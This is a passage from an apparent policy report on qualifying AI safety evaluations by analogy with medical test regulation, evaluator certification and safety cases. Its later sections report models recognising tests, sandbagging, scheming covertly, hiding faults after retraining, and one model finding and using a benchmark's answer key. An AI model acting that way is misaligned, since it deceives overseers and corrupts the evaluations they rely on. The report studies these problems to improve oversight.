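One rule in the code comes close to qualifying a benchmark score as grounds for clearing a model. A developer can skip parts of the process, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that materially raises the risk. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full process. The rule specifies the decision, the cut-off and when the exemption lapses, but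 not how reliably the benchmarks must detect a more dangerous model. A model on sale before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

#### Government guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of practices for choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, built on the draft in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before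 they start, compare AI graders with people, and read transcripts for signs of cheating.

Its most useful rule, on elicitation, is that evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another they haven't seen. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the reported score. At those proportions, the worked example's 200 scored questions would require about 600 more for tuning. Both documents are voluntary. The network's document also excludes trials of human uplift and the interpretation of results, so it leaves open what a score would justify.

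NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) also describes how organisations can build a customised set of tests for their own objectives in four stages. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes this starting point, because organisations can become good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk. A qualification programme would face the same danger.

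#### The FDA's framework for AI in drug submissions

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The AI is therefore the measuring instrument, and the patient is still a person or a drug. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What to Provide* describes its aim as establishing the credibility of an AI model's output for a specific context of use. The company goes through seven steps:

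1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A safety team could follow the same steps, with "evaluation" in place of "model". A troubleshooting score that is one of ten pieces of evidence would need less support than a score that decides a release by itself. If the evidence for a score is weak, a company could also give the score less influence, which is often cheaper than running another trial.

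The FDA's framework does not set a general pass mark, and each company assesses its model for its own submission. The process is therefore more like accepting a biomarker in a single drug's file than qualifying one. A similar framework for AI evaluations would improve each developer's reasoning, but every developer would have to start again.

### Who could qualify an evaluation, and who would pay?

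A qualifying body would need access to unreleased models and secret questions, independence from developers, and enough authority for its decisions to matter. No existing body has all three and also the job of judging evaluations. The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal position, because developers who follow the EU code send it reports on their models and must provide details of their evaluations on request. But the code doesn't ask it to approve evaluations for general use. The US and UK institutes have more experience testing models, but their guidance is voluntary. They also develop evaluations, so they would sometimes judge their own work. The FDA avoids this problem by reviewing evidence that applicants submit.

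Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found that no standards yet existed for the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations and proposed an EU taskforce to develop them. Such a body could set the evidence requirements, and the AI Office could make the decisions.

Qualified testers may also be scarce. The EU code requires outside evaluators for most new models, but it excuses developers who search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and find nobody suitable. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer. A fee for a single test does not necessarily create dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one company would have a reason to please that company.

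The biomarker programme has moved slowly partly because one applicant pays for evidence that everyone can use. This problem may be less severe for AI, since a few large developers would use a qualified evaluation repeatedly. They could share the cost through the Frontier Model Forum, which helped to fund Hong and colleagues' trial. Developers would have more reason to pay for a clearance, which could save them the expense of safeguards, than for an alarm, which can only cost them money. Governments should therefore probably pay for the alarms, and for independent checks of the evidence that developers submit for clearances.

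### Secret questions that change

Evaluators have to keep the questions secret and replace them when they leak, but a regulator could still qualify the method. It would approve the topics, the procedure for writing and checking questions, the elicitation, the grader and the cut-off, and accept any set of questions that met the specification. The claim would then be about a model's skill across all questions of that kind.

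According to ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and warns that the two may differ and need different calculations. In a study of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST found that a statistical model that accounts for how difficult each question is can estimate the wider accuracy more efficiently than the usual methods.

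Each new set of questions will be slightly easier or harder than the last. Testing companies handle this by *equating*, or adjusting scores so that they have the same meaning on both versions. If evaluators run five older models on both sets and the models average 4 points lower on the new one, the evaluators should lower the cut-off from 34% to about 30%. Otherwise, a model could earn clearance merely because the questions were harder. Evaluators can also use both sets to look for leaks. If a new model does much better than the older models on the old questions but not on the new ones, its developer may have trained it on the old questions.

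Testing a model on its developer's computers can reveal the test questions to the developer. The EU code forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. NIST has begun to run its own blind tests through the voluntary AI Technology Evaluation, which gives models unseen data to process (Defense One, 2026). The first tasks are in image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they set a precedent for blind testing but not for testing dangerous capabilities.

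Secrecy makes faulty questions harder to find. Regulators could ask an independent body to confirm details that developers can't publish, as STREAM recommends, but a general confirmation would not reveal a badly written question. Regulators might be unable to publish even retired biology questions if these contained hazardous details, so they would need to let vetted outside biologists inspect the questions for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in coding benchmarks.

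## Should developers' in-house evaluations be treated like laboratory-developed tests?

No regulator qualifies AI evaluations, so developers decide for themselves how far to trust the ones they write. The similar category in medicine is the *laboratory-developed test*, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, unlike a kit that a manufacturer sells to many laboratories. The United States checks the two kinds of test very differently, and in 2024 the FDA tried to bring them under the same rules.

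### Two routes for a medical test

The FDA regulates test kits as medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, low-risk kits usually need no clearance before sale. Makers of moderate-risk kits generally have to notify the FDA first, and makers of high-risk kits need premarket approval, which involves the most rigorous review. CMS's *Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs) Frequently Asked Questions* (2013) explains that the FDA assesses clinical as well as analytical validity in these reviews.

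A laboratory-developed test instead falls under laboratory certification, which CMS runs under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). CMS certifies the laboratory rather than each test. The laboratory must employ qualified staff, calibrate its instruments and monitor the quality of its work, and its director must ensure that its methods are good enough for patient care. It must also demonstrate each test's analytical validity, according to AACC (2021), a professional society for laboratory scientists. But CMS states that its programme "does not address the clinical validity of any test". A laboratory could therefore keep its certificate while selling an accurate measurement of a protein as a sign of a disease that the protein does not predict.

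Laboratories use this route for most newborn screening and for much genetic testing of cancers. A single laboratory can also use it to serve a whole country, since doctors can post samples. ConsumerAffairs reports that GRAIL sells Galleri, which missed the main goal of its English trial, as a laboratory-developed test.

### Proficiency testing

Certified laboratories must also take part in *proficiency testing*, in which an outside programme sends the same samples to many laboratories without telling them what the samples contain. CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) describes the usual arrangement as five samples for each test, about three times a year. The laboratory must handle them like patients' samples, with the same staff, instruments and number of repeats. Staff may not discuss their results with another laboratory before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere. A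 laboratory that does so can lose its certificate, and its owner can be barred from running a laboratory for two years. A laboratory that repeatedly fails proficiency testing may have to stop offering the test.

The scheme catches bad laboratories better than mediocre ones. If four correct results out of five is a pass, a laboratory that gets 10% of samples wrong will pass a round 92% of the time, and one that gets 30% wrong will pass about half its rounds. Staff also know which samples come from the programme, so they may take extra care with them despite the rules.

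Proficiency testing covers only a limited list of substances. For other tests, a laboratory has to check its accuracy at least twice a year, for example by splitting a patient's sample with another laboratory that offers the same test. This is difficult if no other laboratory offers it. In proficiency testing, CMS notes that when laboratories disagree too much for the programme to settle on a right answer, they all receive an artificial score of 100%. Even perfect agreement between laboratories would not show that a substance predicts disease.

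### The FDA's rule and the Texas ruling

The FDA long maintained that it had authority over laboratory-developed tests but chose not to use it. *FDA and CMS Statement* (Shuren and Hughes, 2024) explains that the agency adopted this policy half a century ago, when the tests were mostly simple, local and done in small numbers. On 6 May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in its ordinary requirements, including review before use for most tests, over about four years.

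Shuren and Hughes, who were senior officials at the two agencies, argue that the tests had outgrown the policy. Some could have led doctors to overtreat or undertreat heart disease, give cancer patients the wrong drugs, or misdiagnose autism and Alzheimer's disease. They also think the exemption discouraged other companies from developing kits that many laboratories could use, because those companies had to meet a higher standard. In their view, expanding laboratory certification would not solve the problem, since CMS lacks the expertise to establish whether a test works.

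ACLA (2024), the trade association for clinical laboratories, emphasised speed. It credits laboratory-developed tests with much of the innovation in diagnostics and asked Congress to let laboratories make minor changes without a new review. AMP, which represents molecular pathologists, argues that designing and running such a test is part of medical practice, and that existing law gives CMS enough authority. The American Hospital Association stressed local need, telling MedTech Dive that the FDA's rule would probably have led many hospital laboratories, particularly small ones, to stop offering safe and effective tests. The FDA estimated that the rule would cost about $1.3 billion a year.

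The FDA might also have struggled with the workload. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Phones a Friend* (2024) cites the agency's estimate that submissions could rise up to twenty-fold in a single year, and criticizes it for having no stated plan to handle them. The post also mentions a middle course, in which New York State reviews certain laboratory tests, including their clinical validation data, before use.

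Neither side had good evidence on the size of the problem. The FDA had a list of bad tests but no estimate of what share of tests were bad. The predictions of lost services came from hospitals and laboratories that would have had to pay for compliance.

On 31 March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests in cases brought by ACLA, AMP and others. It held that the FDA had exceeded its authority because a "device" is a physical object and such a test is a service. The court interpreted the statutes and did not assess whether the tests worked. The FDA didn't appeal, and on 19 September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations, as AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports.

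Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025) says that the FDA has gone back to choosing not to enforce its rules on laboratory-developed tests, while the Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as placing the tests outside the FDA's jurisdiction, so that only Congress could bring them back under it. On either reading, a test that several laboratories make or use doesn't qualify for the exemption.

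### Europe's conditions for in-house tests

European Union law also exempts in-house tests from most of its rules, but on stricter conditions. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) sets them out. Only a health institution, such as a hospital or public laboratory, can use the exemption, and it may not transfer the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. The test must meet the law's general safety and performance requirements. The institution must run a quality system, review its experience of using the test with patients and publish a declaration that it complies.

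The institution must also justify why no equivalent test on the market would meet its patients' needs, which makes the in-house test an exception for local need. US laboratory certification has no such condition, and an American laboratory can sell its own test nationally in competition with an approved kit.

The EU deferred some of these conditions, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the requirement that no equivalent exists and the ban on supplying tests to other health institutions, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. EFLM, the European federation for laboratory medicine, welcomed the first change and describes the second more narrowly, as allowing transfers justified by patient safety or public health. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted a position that would also give in-house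 devices some flexibility, Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports.

### Which AI evaluations are in-house tests?

AI evaluations fall into three groups with rough medical counterparts. The pairings are original here.

| AI evaluation | Medical counterpart | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes it, runs it on its own model and judges the result | Laboratory-developed test | Nobody outside can check the tasks, the elicitation or the cut-off |
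| Anyone can run a shared suite | Kit | No regulator has reviewed it, and each user may run it differently |
| An outside body tests the model | Independent laboratory | The developer controls access, time and often payment |

A shared evaluation suite can become an in-house one when a developer modifies it. AACC explains that regulators count any modification of an FDA-cleared kit as a new laboratory-developed test. By the same rule, OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA is an in-house evaluation, and evidence about the original does not automatically apply to it.

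The main difference from medicine is that an AI developer tests its own product, whereas a medical laboratory tests other people's samples and is paid whether the result is positive or negative. A positive result can delay the developer's release or require expensive safeguards. The developer therefore has a reason to accept a low score without looking much further, while a company that sells a medical test has a reason to exaggerate the test's accuracy. Laboratory certification mainly guards against incompetence, so it would do little to prevent a skilled team from giving up too early on eliciting a capability.

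The developer's decision also affects every user of the model. The FDA originally left in-house tests alone because they were simple and local, but those reasons don't apply to a dangerous-capability evaluation, even if only one company ever runs it.

The argument from speed does apply to developers' in-house evaluations. Requiring a regulator to approve the new cybersecurity test that OpenAI built to assess Astra would have delayed a useful warning. Developers should probably be free to use unapproved evaluations to raise an alarm, as laboratories are free to develop tests. But if a developer wants to use a low score to justify leaving out safeguards, an outside body should repeat the evaluation or at least check it.

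Europe's conditions suggest a further rule, that a developer using its own evaluation for a release decision would have to publish a declaration explaining why no shared suite was adequate. It might have a good reason, such as that the suite had leaked or that no suite covered the capability. But it couldn't replace a difficult shared test with an easier one of its own without explaining why.

### The first steps towards certifying evaluators

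AI testing has no equivalent of the CLIA certificate. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. Several American states have begun to legislate anyway, often using the term *independent verification organisation* for a licensed outside evaluator. The position as of October 2026 was:

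| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets evaluators apply for official designation, but requires no developer to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Creates a registry that AI auditors must join by 2029 |
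| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five approved verifiers; companies that pass gain some help in civil lawsuits |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would require the largest developers to undergo assessment by federally licensed verifiers every six months |

Illinois makes the audit compulsory but names no body to decide who is qualified to carry it out. The law requires only that auditors be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. California has a body to approve evaluators but does not require developers to hire an evaluator. A medical laboratory faces both requirements, since it cannot test patients without a certificate.

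Developers have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who would work inside the company with access much like an employee's and see models before release. This could address a common complaint from outside testers, that they get limited access and very short deadlines. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over what the evaluators may publish have already put their independence in doubt. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

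Outside evaluators have also begun to write their own rules. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped develop with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks developers for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, states which versions it received, and discloses whether the developer paid it. It takes no funding that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

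SecureBio also keeps a private set of questions that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest, since a gap could mean that questions have leaked. Developers receive only summary statistics and may not train on any of the material. These practices resemble a laboratory's quality procedures, but SecureBio reports them itself and no inspector checks them.

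#### Competence and payment

Kalkar and colleagues distinguish an evaluator's competence from the validity of the method, much as laboratory certification covers a lab's competence but not a test's clinical validity. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran a biology benchmark correctly without knowing whether the benchmark predicts danger. Kalkar and colleagues propose that licensing bodies start by checking what they can now, such as expertise and documented procedures, and require validated methods as these become available. Until then, evaluators would have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. This requirement would be a useful addition to the Illinois audits, because readers may otherwise take a clean report as proof that the model is safe.

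Kalkar and colleagues also want to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one credit rating agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues would have the law require developers to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. Most of the group work for evaluation organisations, which could gain from such a fund, but the problem with credit ratings is well known. A fund would not create more evaluators, though, and they acknowledge that the present pool is small and has close social ties to the developers' staff.

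### Proficiency testing for AI evaluators

The nearest thing to proficiency testing among AI evaluators is a series of joint exercises by national AI institutes. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on academic knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. Such exercises can show where different set-ups give different scores. But nobody knew the model's true ability beforehand, so the institutes could compare their results only with one another.

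Planted-case models could supply the right answers. An organiser would train five versions of an open model, give some of them a hidden fault, and send all five to each developer's evaluation team and to outside evaluators. Treutlein and colleagues' blind audit resembled one round of this scheme. A single round would be weak evidence of a team's skill, because a team that guessed at random would get at least four of the five right 19% of the time. It would do so in three consecutive rounds less than 1% of the time.

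The rule about treating test samples like patients' samples would matter even more than it does in medicine, because the results of an AI evaluation depend so much on effort. Teams would have to use the same staff, elicitation and number of days as they would before a real release. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some test cases in evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. A developer's own team would notice these cases because it knows which models the company has trained, though an outside evaluator that reaches models only through an interface might not.

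A cheaper exercise would test judgement instead of measurement. The organiser would send several safety teams the same scores and transcripts from one model and ask each team which safeguards it would require. The exercise would need neither a dangerous model nor access to anyone's trade secrets. The specialists in Gupta and colleagues' study disagreed widely about how dangerous the same attack plans were, so safety teams could well reach different decisions from identical results.

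## Where does the medical template break down?

Even a certified evaluator using a qualified evaluation would face five problems that medical laboratories seldom meet in the same form. A model may recognise that it is being tested. Developers train models to score well on the test. A new model may differ in kind from the models researchers used to validate the test, and developers may replace it before researchers finish validating the test on it. People also use one general system for many different purposes.

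### The model may recognise the test

Looking for a strep infection doesn't change it, but an AI model may work out from a test's text that it is probably being evaluated. It could then behave well only during the test, fail on purpose to hide a skill, or behave worse than usual because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Evaluators may not even know whether the test makes the model look better or worse than it should.

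*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if a transcript came from a test or from real use. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than their predecessors.

Asking models whether they were being tested probably overstates how often they notice unprompted, and counting their spontaneous remarks about it understates this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate of spontaneous remarks fell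 from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who counted only the remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about tests, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open models in which similar changes had small effects at most. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in a third of episodes, the measured rate would be 34%, five points lower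 than if the model never suspected a test. But an obviously hazardous task might prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that the evaluators probably wanted it to finish pouring a chemical, and it did so.

Doctors have a milder version of the problem. Some patients' blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it, so doctors send them home with a monitor that takes readings for 24 hours. People with diabetes may eat carefully before a clinic visit, so doctors measure a form of haemoglobin that reflects blood sugar over about three months. Both measurements reflect the patient's ordinary life.

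AI evaluators can do something similar by taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the new model write its own. This works best for common faults, since models rarely have a chance to cause a catastrophe in real conversations. The UK AI Security Institute also acknowledges that its present tests might not catch a sophisticated model, which might sabotage work only when confident of success.

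Researchers also check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes it is being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models it studied.

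Separating two kinds of prompt is easier than establishing whether a model recognised a particular test. To study the harder problem, Donnelly and colleagues made a planted-case model that adds a § sign to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but seldom mentions the evaluation in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity reliably predicted which answers would have the sign. The sign is an imperfect label, because it appeared on about 15% of answers to real users, though some of those users may have been testing the model.

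A model's recognition that it is being tested matters less when evaluators measure skill, because the model still has to answer the questions. Its score is usable if it tries its best, but not if it fails deliberately or cheats. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. In tests of honesty or obedience, however, recognition alone undermines the measurement.

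### Developers train towards the score

An AI evaluation can become less accurate because developers use its results to decide how to train a model further. By contrast, testing one patient for strep doesn't make the next patient's infection harder to detect, at least in the short run.

Suppose developers train 100 models, 20 of which have a serious fault, and an audit catches 16 of the 20 with no false alarms (these figures are invented). If the developers discard the 16, they release 84 models, of which four, or about 5%, are faulty. If they instead retrain the 16 until all 16 pass, and retraining removes the fault from half of them but only hides it in the rest, they release 100 models that have all passed the audit, and 12 are faulty. Something like this may already have happened. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that training against covert behaviour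 reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests.

The nearest medical counterpart is a pathogen that escapes detection. In 2006, chlamydia cases in the Swedish county of Halland unexpectedly fell by 25%, according to *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*. Researchers ran samples on both the county's usual test and one with a different genetic target, and 13% were positive only on the second. A variant of the bacterium had lost the stretch of DNA that two widely used tests, from Abbott and Roche, were designed to find. People with the variant tested negative, went untreated and infected others.

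Sweden also had a natural control group, because some counties used a third test with a different target. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues found in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (2008) that the variant made up 20% to 64% of cases in counties that had used the Abbott or Roche tests, and 7% to 19% in the other counties. They cite an estimate that laboratories missed about 8,000 cases in 2006.

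Malaria is a continuing example. Most rapid tests for the deadliest malaria parasite detect a protein called HRP2, and some parasites have lost the gene for it. Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, studied 12,572 people with symptoms and estimated that these tests would miss 9.7% of cases. The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests at 5%. The parasites' DNA showed signs of strong, recent selection for losing the gene, which Feleke and colleagues attribute to the policy of treating people according to the test result. Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, report parasites without the gene in 40 of 47 countries surveyed, and estimate that losing it reduces a parasite's ability to spread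 by only about 4%.

Testing doesn't explain every deletion. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found deletions from before rapid tests were in wide use, and in Peru they emerged in places that had never relied on these tests. *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* found that they were rare in Kenya both before and after rapid tests were introduced nationally. The Ethiopian samples suggest that a test can favour parasites it misses without creating them, because removing the ones it detects is enough. Similarly, developers who kept whichever models passed an audit could favour models with problems the audit misses, even if they never trained on it.

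The best reply also comes from Sweden's experience, where the lesson was to keep a second test with a different target and investigate when the two disagree. Abbott and Roche both released tests with two targets in 2008. AI evaluators could similarly keep an evaluation that developers never train against, but they would need to notice a disagreement sooner than doctors did, because a developer can select among many versions of a model in weeks. The Swedish variant probably spread for about five years before anyone noticed it.

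### Each new model may be a new kind of patient

A sensitivity of 90% is useful to a doctor because the next patient will probably resemble the patients in the study. An AI evaluation's sensitivity may not carry over to the next model, because that model could have a new design, new training methods and skills that no earlier model had. Few frontier models exist, so researchers can't fix this by taking a larger sample.

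Li and colleagues found direct evidence that a method may not carry over from one model to another. They asked each model several questions about every transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a real need. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The researchers therefore chose the questions separately for each model, using 20% of the transcripts, and checked the result on the rest.

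Developers hope to detect weaker "precursor" skills before dangerous ones appear, and to assume that a model without the precursors is safe to develop further. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, so a model could gain the dangerous skills between two tests. Both kinds of skill may also appear together, perhaps because one improvement in training produces both, and then testing more often wouldn't help.

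Doctors face a similar uncertainty when a pathogen changes. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* describes a second variant, found in Finland in 2019, that a different company's test missed, probably because of a change to another part of the bacterium's genetic material. The test's accuracy on earlier strains had not revealed this weakness. About a year after the discovery, *Validation of an Aptima-format Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis (FI-nvCT) surveillance* (Weinbaum, Williams and colleagues, 2020) presented a test designed to detect the new strain, with a measured sensitivity and specificity of 100%.

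The corresponding response for AI is to recalibrate the audit on the new model itself. Evaluators can plant a fault in a copy of the model and check that the audit still finds it, so they don't have to rely only on evidence from older models. This tests the audit on the right model but not on a naturally occurring fault, and it doesn't work for skills that nobody knows how to plant.

### Developers replace models before the evidence is ready

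The FDA took about 23 months to review the last submission for GLDH, the liver marker, after its applicants had spent years on earlier ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 11 weeks later. At that pace, the company would release about nine more models during a 23-month review. Trials with people become outdated just as quickly, as Hong and colleagues found when GPT-5 came out during theirs.

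Medicine can move faster when part of the work is already done. Some Swedish counties switched chlamydia tests within months because another company already sold one that worked. The redesigned tests took more than a year. Vaccine makers change the strains in the seasonal flu vaccine without a new trial of whether it prevents illness, because regulators have already accepted the manufacturing method.

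AI evaluators could likewise validate a method slowly, then apply it quickly to each new model. They could repeat the easier checks, on the grader and the elicitation, for every model, but not a laboratory trial, so the evidence linking scores to real danger would always come from older models.

AI developers also have some choice about how fast they move. A drug company has to wait for its evidence, and an AI developer without evidence could likewise keep the stronger safeguards until it has some. Competitors might not wait, which raises the question of who has the power to impose a delay, but that doesn't make an unvalidated score any more reliable. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that AI systems that automate AI research could improve too quickly for human evaluators to keep up.

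### One model has countless uses

The FDA can write a narrow context of use because a drug trial has a defined purpose. Generative AI systems are open-ended by design, so Weidinger and colleagues conclude that evaluation of these systems can't be "one size fits all". The same model may tutor a child, write software and control a robot. A qualified biology evaluation therefore covers only a small part of the uses that releasing the model allows.

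Results may not carry over even between closely related uses. In *SayDo*, models suspected they were being tested in 19% of episodes when they answered a single request, but in 6% when they controlled a robot step by step.

Like AI models, people have countless abilities, and doctors certify that a pilot is fit to fly or a patient is fit for surgery, not that anyone is safe in general. A decision to release a model could similarly rest on a list of contexts of use, one for each serious danger. But the remaining risks add up. If ten evaluations each had an independent 1% chance of missing a danger, the chance of missing at least one would be nearly 10%.

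The list will also be incomplete. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, and that a model trained on unusual data, such as genetic sequences, might have skills that no one would think to look for. Drug regulators have the same problem with unapproved uses of a medicine, and rely heavily on reports of side effects.

### How far the usual remedies go

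Four remedies recur in these replies. Regulators can qualify methods instead of scores, make qualifications expire, keep test questions hidden, and monitor models after release. The ratings below are this report's own.

| Problem | Qualify methods | Renew regularly | Hide questions | Monitor use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognises the test | Little help | Little help | Little help | Helps |
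| Developers train towards the score | Some help | Some help | Helps | Some help |
| New kinds of model | Some help | Helps | No help | Some help |
| Rapid replacement | Helps | Costs time | No help | Helps |
| Countless uses | No help | Little help | No help | Helps |

Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training a model on the answers, but it does little to keep the model from recognizing a test, because unseen questions still look like test questions.

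How soon a qualification should expire depends on how quickly the evaluation's accuracy decays. In the worked example of a context of use, a low score could justify clearance only if the evaluation flagged at least 64% of dangerous models. Nobody has measured the real rate of decay, but suppose the evaluation's sensitivity starts at 90% and falls by five points with each generation of models. It would be 65% after five generations and 60%, below the minimum, after six. If a generation lasts 11 weeks, regulators would have to renew the qualification about once a year.

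Monitoring is the only remedy that covers uses nobody planned for. Weidinger and colleagues also want its findings to improve the tests. For example, if monitoring showed that people often misunderstood working code, evaluators should start testing whether the code is readable. But monitoring detects harm after it has begun, and a developer can't monitor stolen copies of a model or a model that anyone may download. Monitoring suits frequent, moderate harms much better than a single catastrophe.

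### Which conclusions survive

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases such as GPT-4 Turbo's that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. They allow one exception in principle. Evaluators could rule out misuse if they were better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, for instance because only they could retrain it. That advantage would disappear if somebody stole the model. The exception also wouldn't cover a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no person had managed to draw out.

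They are equally doubtful about tempting a model to misbehave when it appears that nobody is watching. Misbehaviour is evidence of a fault, but a model that behaves well may only have recognised the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this into a calculation, which doesn't require the model to be "aware" in any deep sense. For a given behaviour they define:

evaluation differential = rate in test-like settings − rate in ordinary use

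Suppose that a model schemes in 5% of tests, and that the developer's limit for ordinary use is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points lower in tests than in ordinary use (a differential of −20 points), the estimated rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the model fails. An average over both settings hides this difference. A model that refuses every harmful request in tests and none in ordinary use has the same 50% average as one that refuses half of them in both settings.

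A known differential weakens some conclusions more than others. The finding that a model did something in the test still holds, but an estimate that it does so 5% of the time becomes a rough guide at best, and a claim that it does so less often than the limit allows may be false. Vishwarupe and colleagues call a conclusion undetermined when nobody can estimate the differential, as with a scenario that exists only as a test. Many evaluations of catastrophic behaviour would fall into this category, which limits how much the calculation can help where the stakes are highest.

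### Safety cases instead of staged validation

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use. British regulators have required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The method suits one-of-a-kind systems because it doesn't require measuring accuracy across a population of similar systems.

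Suppose a developer can't rule out that a model could help novices make a biological weapon. Its safety case could assume that the model can, and argue that the release is still safe because filters block the dangerous answers, staff detect and ban people who get around them, and security prevents theft of the model. Each step would need its own evidence, such as how long skilled testers took to defeat the filters. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest step instead of debating an overall score.

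Writing the argument out also shows what it depends on. If a case needs three independent steps to hold and each is 95% likely to, the whole case is only about 86% likely to hold. According to Barnett and Thiergart, many current safety cases assume that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursors before the dangerous capability appears. They consider neither assumption well supported. Li and colleagues add that a case built on an easily recognised benchmark must allow that the model may behave differently in use.

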